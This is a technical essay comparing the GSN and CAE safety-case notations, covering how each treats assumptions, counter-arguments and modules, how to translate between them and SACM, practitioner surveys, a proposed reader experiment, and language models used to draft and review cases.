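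In GSN, the author can state completeness as a goal, which needs support, or as an assumption. In one of SCSC's examples, "all relevant hazards are identified" is a goal. In SCSC's pattern for software arguments, the completeness of the list of software contributions is a goal, but the statement that all *system* hazards have been correctly identified is an assumption.

The pattern may treat the second statement differently because the software team isn't usually responsible for finding system hazards. An assumption would then be sensible, since it shows another team what the software argument depends on them to establish. This works only if that team supports the statement in its own part of the case. A reviewer should therefore check where each GSN assumption is supported. If it isn't supported anywhere and could reasonably be doubted, it should be a goal.

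GSN assumptions do have the advantage of applying to everything below the goal they are attached to. Suppose the fault tree figures for both H2 and H3 depend on the operator testing the protection systems every month. A GSN author can state this assumption once, at G2. A CAE side-claim belongs to a single step, so the author has to state the condition for H2 and again for H3, and may forget the second. But because GSN assumptions apply so widely, one unsupported GSN statement near the top of a large case can affect hundreds of goals.

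Rushby raises a further problem with both notations. Some claims make sense only if others are true, so a reader needs to know which claims in a step may rely on which. He considers letting each sub-claim assume all the others, but this would allow circular reasoning. For example, an author might claim that the controller's commands are safe because a monitor blocks any dangerous ones, and that the monitor works because the controller sends it correct data. Even though each claim would be true if the other were, both could be false.

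His compromise is to let a sub-claim rely only on earlier sub-claims in the same step. An author would then have to establish one of the two claims about the controller and monitor without relying on the other.

### Unfinished work and borrowed claims

A GSN author can draw a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy to show that the argument below it is undeveloped. If a goal has neither support nor a diamond, the author has probably forgotten something. CAE's basic elements include no such mark. The author's software may provide one, but another team's may show it differently or not at all. A reviewer with a printed CAE diagram may therefore be unable to tell whether an unsupported claim was left for later or overlooked. The placeholder side-claims that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend help if authors use them.

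The diamond applies only to goals and strategies. An author can draw the solution "formal verification" under the claim about hazard H1 months before anyone finishes the proof, and the circle will look the same before and after. The same is true of an evidence node in CAE. SCSC tells reviewers to check that each item of evidence exists and supports its claim. For a claim that the developers have closed every hazard in the log, the reviewer should open the log. The tables that SCSC recommends for repetitive arguments have a similar problem, because a blank cell may mean either that an entry doesn't apply or that nobody filled it in.

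Links between separately written parts are harder to check. In GSN, an author can use a claim from another module by drawing an "away goal", which repeats the claim's text and names the module it came from. Under SCSC's rules, an author who links to an away goal also asserts that the claim's context in the other module is consistent with the context in this one. The link doesn't show whether the author checked this. SCSC says the author should "ideally" add a table to record such checks, but the diagram is valid without it.

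Suppose the supplier of the primary protection system changes the context of its claim to exclude maintenance periods but keeps the claim's wording. The main developer's away goal still matches the claim word for word, although the plant may rely on the protection system during maintenance. SCSC suggests that suppliers consider giving a claim a new identifier when its scope changes, and that a large project keep an index of which module versions belong together. Neither measure helps if the supplier doesn't notice that the change matters to anyone else.

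CAE offers no better solution. Rushby says that CAE's support for modules is built on GSN's, so he has the same concerns about both. He wants authors to state the conditions on a claim where they define it, and software to check those conditions wherever someone uses the claim. In 2015 he found no tools that did this for GSN. A reviewer can partly compensate for the missing checks by asking who compared the two contexts, and for which versions.

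### Drawing a counter-argument

Basic CAE and GSN diagrams have no obvious place for evidence against a claim. GSN once had a "problem" symbol for this purpose. SCSC illustrates it with a trial in which a system failed more often than its fault tree predicted. SCSC now discourages the symbol, and in 2021 it introduced a fuller method, the dialectic extension.

Here is how a reviewer might use the extension to object to the claim about H2.

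1. The reviewer adds a goal, "a single power fault can disable both components", and supports it with the wiring diagram.
2. A dashed arrow connects this goal to the part of the argument that the reviewer is challenging.
3. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over that part.
4. The author may then challenge the reviewer's goal, perhaps with an inspection report showing that each component has a backup battery. If the report is convincing, the cross moves to the reviewer's goal, and the original argument stands again.

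SCSC warns that people often challenge valid evidence when the real problem is how the author has used it. The fault tree may be a correct calculation for components that fail independently, so the reviewer should challenge the link from the fault tree to the claim about H2. If the reviewer crosses out the fault tree itself, the claim about H3 also loses its support, even if the shared power supply has nothing to do with H3.

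SCSC leaves it to experts to judge how far a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument. In one of its examples, three goals support a top goal and a challenge defeats one of them. The experts decide that the top goal still holds, though with weaker support. This is hard to reconcile with SCSC's definition of support as one indivisible inference from all three goals, which implies that two shouldn't be enough. If two are enough, the author should explain why the third was there. SCSC suggests recording the experts' reasons in the accompanying text, but doesn't require it.

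The meaning of a cross depends on the team's process. In SCSC's illustration, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, but SCSC also allows a process in which the challenge is only an open question until the team resolves it. A reviewer needs to know which process the team followed before interpreting a cross or its absence.

SCSC strongly recommends that authors challenge their own arguments, but they can draw a complete GSN case without recording a single objection. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for counter-arguments, or defeaters, while they build the case, record each one with its resolution, and assess any doubts that remain. A finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. This high standard depends on a judgement about which doubts are credible.

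A GSN author can also remove challenges from the final diagram once they are resolved. SCSC suggests storing them in an earlier version, in a side-argument or on a hidden layer. This keeps the diagram readable, but readers then can't tell whether a diagram without challenges went through a long, hostile review or none at all. A reviewer should ask to see the objections that the team rejected and who raised them.

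### Whether answering a doubt raises confidence

People disagree about whether answering a defeater strengthens a claim. Some think it only restores the claim's earlier status, since removing an objection adds no new support. Others think a claim deserves more confidence once an objection to it has been answered. SCSC's standard contains both views. It describes a successful answer as restoring the target to "a valid status", but it also says that dialectics "add strength" to arguments.

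Some researchers measure confidence by the number of defeaters that an author has identified and eliminated. They call this measure Baconian probability, which is the subject of *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016). One danger is that an author could raise the score by inventing silly objections and answering them.

A small calculation suggests that both views can be right, depending on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose two reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the fault tree figure for H2 is wrong for some reason unrelated to power supplies. The first has never thought about a shared supply, so her confidence in the figure is 95%. When somebody raises the possibility, she gives it a 10% chance of being true, and her confidence falls to

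0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

An inspection then shows that the supplies are separate, which only restores her confidence to its earlier 95%. The second reviewer had given a shared supply the same 10% chance from the start, so the inspection raises his confidence from 85.5% to 95%.

A search for defeaters can also raise confidence if it finds nothing. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a review team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the team finds none, the chance that a flaw remains is

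(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

If the team would find the flaw only 10% of the time, the same result barely lowers the chance, to about 9.1%. A long list of answered defeaters therefore gives little assurance if the people searching were unlikely to find the serious ones.

This favours Assurance 2.0 over an optional extension, because anyone who follows the method has to do the search. But a record of the search only partly shows how good the search was. SCSC points out that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice that something is missing from an argument, and neither notation can supply that knowledge.

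### What went wrong in real safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The Nimrod's safety case did list the hazard, but the people who assessed the hazard had misjudged it.

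Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The people preparing the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified.

GSN's hollow diamonds would have made the unfinished work easier to see, and so would a CAE side-claim that the team had assessed every hazard. But BAE Systems knew which hazards were open, since its own records listed them. A notation can help authors notice work they have forgotten, but it helps much less when they know work is unfinished and choose not to emphasise it, unless a reviewer insists on seeing every open item.

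Haddon-Cave also warned that people using GSN or CAE could fall into the trap of assuming that the system is safe and then looking for evidence to support this, when they should be analysing the risks. Both notations encourage this, since an author typically starts by writing "the system is acceptably safe" at the top and then asks what would support it. A safety case written in prose has the same problem if its author starts from that sentence.

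*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and a reliance on the culture of regulation. A required search for defeaters is the most direct remedy either school offers for the bias. On the Nimrod project, though, people who already believed the aircraft was safe would probably have searched about as well as the weaker team in the calculation above, and independent reviewers would have mattered more than the choice of notation.

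The 2006 study by Greenwell and colleagues also shows the limits of notation. Besides the bad reasons and misuses of language described earlier, they found arguments that left out key evidence. A reader can find a bad reason by studying the argument, but has to know what evidence should be there to notice that some is missing. The study didn't compare CAE with GSN, so it doesn't show whether either leads to fewer errors.

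It is fair to blame a notation if an author could follow all its rules and still mislead a careful reader. GSN is to blame for C2, because the standard supports more than one meaning, and plain CAE is to blame when a reader can't tell whether an unsupported claim is finished. A1 is less clear, because GSN openly labels it as an assumption. A reader who accepts the hazard branch without questioning A1 has missed something the author disclosed.

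## Translating an argument from one notation to the other

Assumption A1 causes a further problem when someone has to redraw the argument in CAE, which has no symbol for a statement that its author deliberately leaves unsupported. This need can easily arise when a main developer keeps its safety case in GSN and buys a protection system from a supplier that works in CAE, because someone then has to fit the two arguments together. Claims and evidence carry over easily, but the material around them is harder to translate, especially if the supplier uses CAE blocks.

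### Element by element

In the tables below, "exact" means a translator can copy the content without changing what it asserts. "Approximate" means the translator has to add or move something, and "lossy" means the other notation cannot express part of the meaning.

From GSN to CAE:

| GSN | Nearest in CAE | Match | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Exact | Nothing |
| Solution | Evidence | Exact | Nothing, but with blocks an argument node has to go above it |
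| Strategy | Argument node | Approximate | Plain CAE accepts the same text; the stricter versions need a type of step, and Assurance 2.0 a reason |
| Context | Text in the claim, or an "Other" node | Lossy | It no longer applies automatically to everything below |
| Assumption | Side-claim | Approximate | The translator has to find support for it |
| Justification | Text in the argument node | Approximate | If it belonged to a goal, it has to go in the claim's text |
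| Undeveloped diamond | None | Lossy | Unfinished claims look the same as forgotten ones |

From CAE to GSN:

| CAE | Nearest in GSN | Match | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Exact for a single sentence, otherwise approximate | Definitions move into context, and then apply to everything below |
| Evidence | Solution | Approximate | A solution is only a noun phrase, so any summary of the document has to go elsewhere |
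| Argument node above sub-claims | Strategy with a justification | Approximate | One node becomes two |
| Type of step | Wording of the strategy | Lossy | The type no longer tells a reviewer which condition to check |
| Side-claim | Sub-goal | Approximate | It still needs support, but looks like any other sub-goal |
| Side-claim | Assumption | Lossy | It no longer needs support |
| Evidence-incorporation node | A justification on the goal above | Lossy | GSN allows no strategy between a goal and a solution |

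Some CAE authors add a hexagonal "Other" node to Adelard's three basic elements. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft for the next version of SACM, describes it as a place for constraints, explanations and context that are not part of the logical argument. A glossary belongs there, but C1, the operating role of the control system, fits badly because it can rule out a fault tree figure as evidence, as in the earlier example of the eight-hour day.

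### The hazard branch in CAE

The hazard branch of the control-system example has ten elements: G2, the three goals about individual hazards, strategy S1, two solutions, C3, C4 and A1. Suppose C3 (the tolerability targets) and C4 (the list of hazards) belong to G2, and A1 belongs to S1.

Translating the argument into plain CAE requires almost no new material. The translator copies the goals, the strategy and the solutions, writes C3 and C4 into the text of the top claim, and puts A1 in the argument node. However, C3 and C4 no longer apply automatically to the claims below, and A1 is easier to miss without its own oval.

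CAE with blocks, and with a reason in every argument node, takes much more work.

1. **Copy the claims.** G4, G5 and G6 stay as they are. In G2, "sufficiently mitigated" becomes "mitigated to the targets in Ref Z". The GSN diagram doesn't state that the phrase means this, so the translator infers it from C3. The translator also drops the word "identified", as Rushby did, so that the claim covers all hazards. Otherwise A1 would have no work to do in this step.
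2. **Turn S1 into a decomposition.** The argument node now needs a reason, for example that the result for each hazard meets the target for its severity. The diagram doesn't give the severities, so the translator has to find them.
3. **Turn A1 into a side-claim.** It now states that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards and that their severities are correct. The hazard analysis in C4 becomes the evidence for it. A new argument node has to explain why that analysis is enough.
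4. **Separate the proof from the system.** Between G4 and the formal verification, the translator adds four nodes: a claim that the software model can't produce H1, an evidence-incorporation node above the proof, a substitution node from the model to the real system, and a side-claim that the two match.
5. **Separate the calculation from the plant.** G5 and G6 each need four similar nodes. The new claim states the probability that the fault tree gives, and the new side-claim states that the analyst's assumptions, such as independent failures and hours of use, hold in the plant.

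The translator has invented 13 nodes (one in step 3, four in step 4 and eight in step 5) and the new wording in the first three steps. The CAE version has 22 nodes, and only nine come from the original diagram. Three of the invented side-claims have no support because the GSN diagram cites nothing that could support them.

C1 and C2 are attached to G1, but they also apply to this branch. In CAE, the translator has to repeat them in every claim that depends on them.

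Some of these additions are guesses. For example, much of step 4 is needed only if the engineers verified a model rather than the installed code itself. The translator should mark every addition and ask the original author to confirm it. Otherwise readers of the CAE version will think the author made claims he or she may never have considered.

### Back to GSN

A second translator who has only the CAE version and wants to keep everything in it would turn the 11 claims, including four side-claims, into goals and the three items of evidence into solutions. The decomposition and the three substitutions would become strategies, each with a justification. The four evidence-incorporation nodes can't become strategies, so their text would go into justifications on the goals above the evidence. The branch, which started with ten elements, would now have 26.

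Its meaning has changed too:

- G2 covers all hazards, where the original covered only the identified ones.
- A1 is a goal with evidence beneath it.
- C4 is that evidence, and no longer defines which hazards the argument is about.
- C3 is part of the wording of G2, so it no longer applies to G5 and G6.
- S1 has a reason, which it lacked before.
- Three new goals state what the proof and the calculations show. Another three state that these results apply to the real system, and have hollow diamonds because nobody has supported them.
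- The former side-claims look like all the other sub-goals.
- The reasons for accepting the evidence are in justifications on goals, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group intends for a different purpose.

A translator in a hurry might turn the side-claims into assumptions. This would make the diagram smaller, but readers would think the author had decided not to support the claim that the software model matches the installed system, when that work is only unfinished.

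The careful version is arguably better than the original, since it shows three gaps that the first diagram didn't. But it revises the argument rather than translating it. The new version makes a stronger claim and relies on more conditions, so somebody would have to review it even if a regulator had approved the original.

### A common data model

The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, offers a single format for storing both kinds of diagram. Its Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) specifies which kinds of item a file may contain and how they may connect. The current formal version is 2.3, from October 2023. OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, but says that anyone seeking to comply with the standard should follow the formal version.

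SACM covers the argument, the records it refers to, and the vocabulary it uses. Each claim has a status, such as "asserted", "assumed", "needs support" or "defeated". Links between items have types, including inference, evidence and context, and a link can have a note about the reasoning.

Two published mappings show how to convert each notation to the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) uses SACM 2.0. Wei, Kelly and colleagues, who wrote it, describe themselves as the originators of GSN and the main contributors to SACM. The other mapping is in OMG's draft for SACM 2.4. Version 2.3 contains no mapping and only refers readers to a web page for each notation. The two mappings mostly agree on the following pairs.

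| SACM | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Claim marked "assumed" | Assumption | Assumption (2019 mapping only) |
| Claim marked "axiomatic" | Justification | None |
| Artefact, or a reference to one | Solution | Evidence |
| Note about the reasoning | Strategy | Argument node |
| Context link | Link to a context | None |

Neither mapping includes side-claims or the types of step in CAE blocks. A side-claim can still go into the file as an ordinary claim, but the file won't record its special role. Wei and colleagues also had to add elements for modules to CAE, because they found none in the notation.

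Strategies and argument nodes need some processing, because they are boxes in a diagram while the SACM note belongs to a link. For S1, the 2019 conversion program looks up the goal above it and the three goals below, creates a single inference from those three to G2, and makes S1 a note. (The printed outline of the program never attaches the note to the inference, presumably by oversight.)

OMG's SACM lets an author attach a note about the reasoning to any type of link, including one from evidence to a claim. The text of an evidence-incorporation node can go in that note, whereas core GSN has no place for it. The note is optional, so an author can use SACM without explaining any step.

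### Whether the data keep the meaning

OMG says that SACM can capture every concept in GSN, though not one to one. This is largely true of an argument's structure, but whether its meaning is preserved depends on how it is converted. The step from G2 and G3 to G1 shows how the conversion can go wrong.

In GSN, the two lines under G1 form one inference that needs both goals, but both mappings turn each line into a separate inference. OMG defines an inference from claim A to claim B as an assertion that if A is true, B is true. Read literally, the converted file therefore means that either controlling the hazards or developing the software properly would be enough to make the system safe. A program that checked the logic could accept G1 even after someone had disproved G3.

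SACM can express the right meaning, because one inference may have several sources, but the converter has to merge the two lines first. The 2.4 draft avoids the problem wherever a CAE diagram has an argument node, because it labels the claims beneath the node as combined. A plain CAE diagram with direct links between claims would have the same fault as the GSN one.

Justifications also gain a meaning their writers may not have intended. Both mappings mark them as axiomatic, which according to Wei and colleagues is for well-agreed facts that need no further support. J1, the unsupported assertion about integrity levels, would go into the file as an agreed fact.

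The mappings also differ on other elements. The 2019 version treats the link to an assumption such as A1 as a context link, but OMG's 2.4 draft treats it as an inference, which makes A1 one of the premises. The 2019 version also stores the link from a GSN solution to its goal as an inference, but the equivalent CAE link as evidence. The same fault tree under the same claim would therefore produce different data depending on which notation the author used. The 2.4 draft corrects this by using an evidence link for both. Neither mapping includes GSN's rule that context applies to everything below it.

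A shared data model therefore preserves structure more reliably than meaning. Two companies that exchange SACM files should agree on a mapping and check a few steps by hand, starting with a claim that has several direct supports.

SACM is better at preserving what the words refer to. In the 2019 paper's example, the term "H1" in a claim points to the entry for H1 in the project's hazard log. If a GSN diagram and a CAE diagram both used that term, readers wouldn't have to infer from the wording whether the diagrams referred to the same hazard.

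OMG's draft suggests that authors use SACM directly, with GSN as an optional notation on top. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, points out that SACM 2.0 had no visual notation of its own. The standard now includes one, which gives engineers a third set of symbols to learn.

### What the tools do

Adelard's ASCE software draws both notations, and Adelard says it fully supports Version 3 of GSN. The firm describes a GSN strategy and a CAE argument node in almost the same words and gives the same two examples for each. One example is only an approach ("argue by considering safety of subsystems"), while the other is a reason ("because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards"). Someone who understands the elements this way can easily move between GSN and plain CAE, because most of the work is changing the shapes of the nodes.

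Adelard's description of GSN allows a solution to support a strategy, which the GSN standard forbids. Someone who relied on that description when translating from CAE with blocks might turn an evidence-incorporation node into a strategy and produce an invalid diagram. Wei and colleagues report that some developers do connect solutions to strategies, and recommend software that checks for this.

A translator can put material that fits nowhere else into the narrative that ASCE stores with each node. This keeps the words of C3, for example, but not its effect on the claims below it. Adelard's descriptions of the two notations do not mention automatic conversion between them. ASCE can exchange data through SACM only if its mapping is up to date. In 2019, Wei and colleagues found that the mapping Adelard published for version 2.0 still used elements from an older version. Adelard may have corrected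 this since.

Wei and colleagues built their own tool, ACME, in which users draw the argument in GSN and use SACM for the records and vocabulary. In 2019 it could convert GSN to SACM, but the CAE editor was still in development. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) focuses instead on connecting a safety case to the engineering files behind it, so that software can find the claims affected by a change. For many projects, this is probably a better reason to adopt SACM than translation.

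Software that reasons about an argument can also make the differences between the notations matter more. Bueno Momčilović and his co-authors wrote a program that reads ASCE files into their GSN ontology, which has a rule that a goal is false if an assumption attached to it is false. Suppose an author attaches A1 to G2, which claims only that the developers have dealt with every hazard they identified. If the plant has a fourth hazard that nobody has listed, A1 is false, so the rule makes G2 false as well, even if the developers have dealt with all the hazards they identified. In CAE, a false side-claim means only that the step no longer supports its claim, which may still be true.

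### Whether CAE is a simplified GSN

The UK Ministry of Defence says that claim trees "can be thought of as a simplified version of GSN". Its guidance lists claims, arguments and evidence as the elements of a claim tree and refers readers to an Adelard paper and to ASCE, though it doesn't name CAE. Its definition of evidence includes assumptions and sub-claims, as Adelard's did in 2004, so the ministry was probably describing an early form of CAE.

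The description is nearly right for plain CAE. Each of its three elements has a close equivalent in GSN, which adds separate shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. Translating the hazard branch into plain CAE mostly meant moving the contents of three of those shapes into the text of other nodes. The exception is that CAE allows an argument node between a claim and its evidence, where GSN does not allow a strategy.

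The ministry's description doesn't fit CAE with blocks. The same branch grew from ten elements to 22, and core GSN has no element that does the job of a side-claim or an evidence-incorporation node. The translation needs an engineer who can find out how severe each hazard is, what the proof was about and whether the fault tree's assumptions hold in the plant. A project manager who relied on the ministry's description might mistake this for clerical work.

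## What practitioners use, and what studies of readers show

Because translation takes so much work, a company has good reason to use the notation its customers and suppliers already use, which is usually GSN. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls GSN the most used graphical notation for assurance cases, and *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most adopted. Both cite earlier papers for this. Researchers who did their own counts also ranked GSN first, but some counted papers or software, which doesn't show what engineers use at work.

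### Papers and tools

*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviews 51 studies of security assurance cases, of which 41 name a notation. GSN appears in 27, CAE in nine, text in six, an extension of CAE in three and concept maps in one, with four studies using both GSN and CAE. These are the notations that researchers suggest, so a method no company has tried counts as much as one in daily use. Companies usually keep their real safety cases confidential, so few can appear in such a review.

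GSN's lead is larger among software tools. Maksimov, Fung and colleagues (*Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools*, 2018) searched four digital libraries and the web and found 46 tools. They had enough information to assess 37, and 32 of those supported GSN. Their search terms included "GSN" but not "CAE", which may have favoured GSN tools, although a search for "safety case" should find most CAE tools too. Some tools, such as ASCE, draw both notations, so the count doesn't show which one their users choose.

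### What 19 practitioners had used

Interviews give a better idea of industrial practice. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, for 16 years on average. Nine had worked on them in the car industry, six in defence, and smaller numbers in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other fields.

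| How they had expressed a case | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| GSN or something like it | 15 |
| Narrative text | 13 |
| CAE | 6 |
| Eliminative Argumentation | 5 |
| Tables, FAN or SACM | 2 or fewer each |

Eliminative Argumentation is a notation in which the author lists reasons to doubt each claim and tries to eliminate them.

Narrative text is far more common among the participants than in the research literature. About two-thirds of the participants had written narrative cases, whereas only six of the 41 security studies used text. Eleven participants had used both narrative and a structured notation, and two had used only narrative.

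The figures record whether participants had used a notation at least once, so an engineer who had worked on twenty GSN cases and one CAE case would count once for each. Some participants may also have forgotten to mention a notation, because the interviewer asked an open question about how they had expressed their cases.

Diemert and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, drawn from their own professional networks. Thirteen participants were in North America, four in the United Kingdom and two elsewhere in Europe. Diemert had already published on Eliminative Argumentation, so his contacts may be more likely than other engineers to use it. The researchers tried to reduce such bias by including contacts of contacts, but they say the results can't support statistical conclusions about practitioners in general. Even with a random sample of 19, if six people had used CAE, the true share among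 practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

Diemert and colleagues also summarise earlier surveys. In a 2012 questionnaire, 52 practitioners rarely used graphical notations and preferred text. In another, published in 2022, 52% of 31 practitioners and researchers used GSN and 26% used text. Some of the difference probably reflects a rapid move to diagrams, but the surveys also reached different kinds of people. The 2012 survey was about managing safety evidence, while everyone interviewed in 2024 had to have worked on an assurance case.

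### How they checked their cases

All 19 participants had used peer or independent review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and nine had used checklists, often based on a standard. One participant's organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that it had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it supports requiring a search for defeaters, which a team can do in either notation.

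Only five participants described going through the argument step by step to check that the premises support each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with reviews that check spelling, style or the use of symbols. A side-claim or a written justification helps only if the reviewer reads the step it belongs to, so the choice between CAE and GSN matters less when reviewers skip steps. One participant warned that asking people to examine every decomposition in a GSN case can become "quite labour intensive".

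Few participants had used the stricter methods that much of the debate between the two schools is about. Three had written separate confidence arguments, such as those that GSN authors attach at assurance claim points, and at most two had used Assurance 2.0.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of methods that calculate confidence as a number, and only two had used one on a real system. Some doubted that the results meant anything, and others objected to the effort required. One method that Diemert and colleagues describe needs two numbers for each node, so a case with 500 nodes would need about 1,000.

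### What regulators require

Twelve of the 19 participants said they wrote assurance cases to comply with a standard, a regulation or a contract. Diemert and colleagues list such requirements in the car industry, rail, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. But a rule can require a safety case without specifying how to draw it. One participant complained that standards require a case but don't cover how to assess confidence in it, and Diemert and colleagues add that standards give too little guidance on constructing one.

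The UK Ministry of Defence has the clearest official position on notation. It recommends GSN or claim trees but accepts other approaches. According to *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, some definitions of a safety case don't require a structured argument. A customer can still ask for a particular notation when the regulator doesn't, so an author should read the contract as well as the standard.

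Lists of standards that endorse assurance cases also need checking. Yu and colleagues include DO-178C in theirs, but Rushby used it as an example of guidelines that set objectives without an explicit argument.

### Why a project chooses one notation

If the rules leave the choice open, many project teams probably choose a notation out of habit. The history of the notations suggests that habits differ between industries, since some of Adelard's early work was in nuclear power and defence companies contributed to the GSN standard. But Diemert and colleagues don't report notations by industry, and only three of their participants had worked on nuclear cases, so their figures can't confirm that the nuclear industry prefers CAE or that defence and aviation prefer GSN.

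The readers of a safety case also vary. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* points out that car manufacturers judge for themselves whether a vehicle meets the applicable safety standard, whereas a regulator must certify civil aircraft. A car company's own reviewers may therefore be the main readers of its safety case, and the company can choose a notation they know. A company that sells to many customers has less freedom, especially if a customer wants to connect the supplier's argument to its own.

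The need for modules is the best technical reason to choose GSN. Wei and colleagues, who helped create GSN, list modules and patterns among its advantages over CAE. They also say that GSN breaks arguments into finer parts, which is true compared with plain CAE but not with CAE blocks. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes, however, that ASCE users have to buy a separate plugin for modules.

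Engineers also have more reason to train in GSN, because its standard is free and those who change jobs are more likely to find colleagues who know it. A participant in Diemert and colleagues' study said universities don't usually teach assurance cases in standard engineering courses. Most people therefore presumably learn the notation their first employer uses.

A project may also choose GSN without a strong reason to reject the alternatives. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai chose it for AdvoCATE, a NASA toolset they have used on safety cases for unmanned aircraft, but they write that other notations would have been suitable.

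One interview participant objected to extra elements such as context and solutions, because "arguments are about premises and reasonings". They would probably prefer FAN, or a CAE diagram with few additions.

### What experiments show about readers

No published experiment appears to compare reviewers using GSN with reviewers using CAE, so the evidence is indirect. GSN's popularity doesn't show that reviewers find more mistakes with it than with CAE.

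*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports a study in which 25 participants used diagrams of the arguments in texts. Overall, the diagrams helped participants interpret the arguments, and they seemed to encourage more critical reading, especially on unfamiliar topics. This gives some support to drawing an argument as a diagram, whichever notation is used. But the study was small, and interpreting a text is easier than finding a missing hazard in a safety case.

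Heavner and Holloway (2017) use psychological research to design the two written formats in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*. They don't test the formats or say which is better, but two of the findings they cite are relevant to the choice between CAE and GSN.

Readers who know little about a subject learn best from a fully explicit text, while readers who know more may learn better if they have to fill some gaps themselves. This suggests a newcomer would benefit from the stated reasons in a strict CAE case, and an expert might benefit from a GSN diagram that leaves out obvious reasons. But learning from an argument is different from checking it. Two experts could remember an argument equally well and still disagree about why one of its steps works.

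The second finding is that repeating information can affect how people receive an argument. Heavner and Holloway worry that repetition could make an assessor overconfident in the system, so they advise authors to state each assumption or piece of context once, at the highest point where it applies. GSN authors already do this, but CAE authors may have to repeat context in several claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether this repetition makes CAE readers overconfident, though an experiment could easily include the question.

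### An experiment that would compare them

A fair experiment would have to separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of the content. If reviewers found more faults in the 22-element CAE version of the hazard branch than in the ten-element GSN original, this might be because the CAE version contains more information. Two comparisons would separate these effects.

The first study would test the symbols by presenting one argument, with identical content, as a GSN diagram, a plain CAE diagram and labelled text. The second study would test the methods. Two groups of trained authors would work from the same engineering documents, one writing a GSN case and the other using CAE with blocks, and other people would review the results. It would also show whether having to justify each step helps authors find faults before anyone else sees the case.

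Researchers would plant known faults in the arguments for the first comparison and in the engineering documents for the second. The control-system example suggests several:

- a fault tree that assumes eight hours of use a day, for a system that runs continuously
- a supplier's claim about version 4, when the plant will install version 5
- no claim about hazards H2 and H3 occurring together
- a change in the meaning of "software" between two levels of the argument.

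The main result would be the number of planted faults that reviewers find. Researchers should also count the sound steps that reviewers wrongly reject, because a notation that prompts more questions may produce more false alarms. They should record how long each review takes and whether the reviewer would approve the system. Reviewers could also explain the argument to someone who hasn't seen it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* similarly describes an experiment on both evaluating and communicating arguments.

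Experience would complicate a study comparing readers of the two notations, because more engineers know GSN than CAE. If experienced reviewers did better with GSN, practice might be the only reason. Researchers could recruit engineers who know neither notation and train them equally, but the results might not apply to experts.

The experiment would also need more people than most studies in this field. Suppose each argument contains ten faults, GSN reviewers find five on average and CAE reviewers find six, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of two. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

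2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63 reviewers,

or 126 in total. If every reviewer instead checked one argument in each notation, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 32 reviewers would be enough. Each person would need two different arguments of similar difficulty, and half of them would start with CAE. With 32 qualified reviewers, a few large companies could run the study together.

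### Language models that write and review cases

Researchers who use language models to write safety cases mostly choose GSN. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) used GPT-4 to write safety cases in structured prose, because the model produces text. The prose still follows GSN's rules, so software can turn it into a diagram.

Yu and colleagues used language models to review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and built prompts from those rules. They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and DeepSeek-R1 did best of the four models, followed by GPT-4.1. But the reviews sometimes contained made-up content or comments too general to help the author, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do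 better.

Ikhwantri and Marijan collected 217 assurance cases in GSN that other researchers had generated with GPT-4o. The cases lacked links between their elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked the same model to add the links, then compared the results with cases written by people. The model's elements matched 99% of the human ones in one of the two collections and 75% in the other. The links matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missing and extra links.

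A wrong link matters because it changes which claims support which. A generated case for the control system could contain every goal in the human version but attach the fault tree to the wrong hazard. Someone who checked only that the expected elements were present would miss the error. Low scores don't prove that the generated arguments were bad, though, since two competent engineers could also connect the same claims differently.

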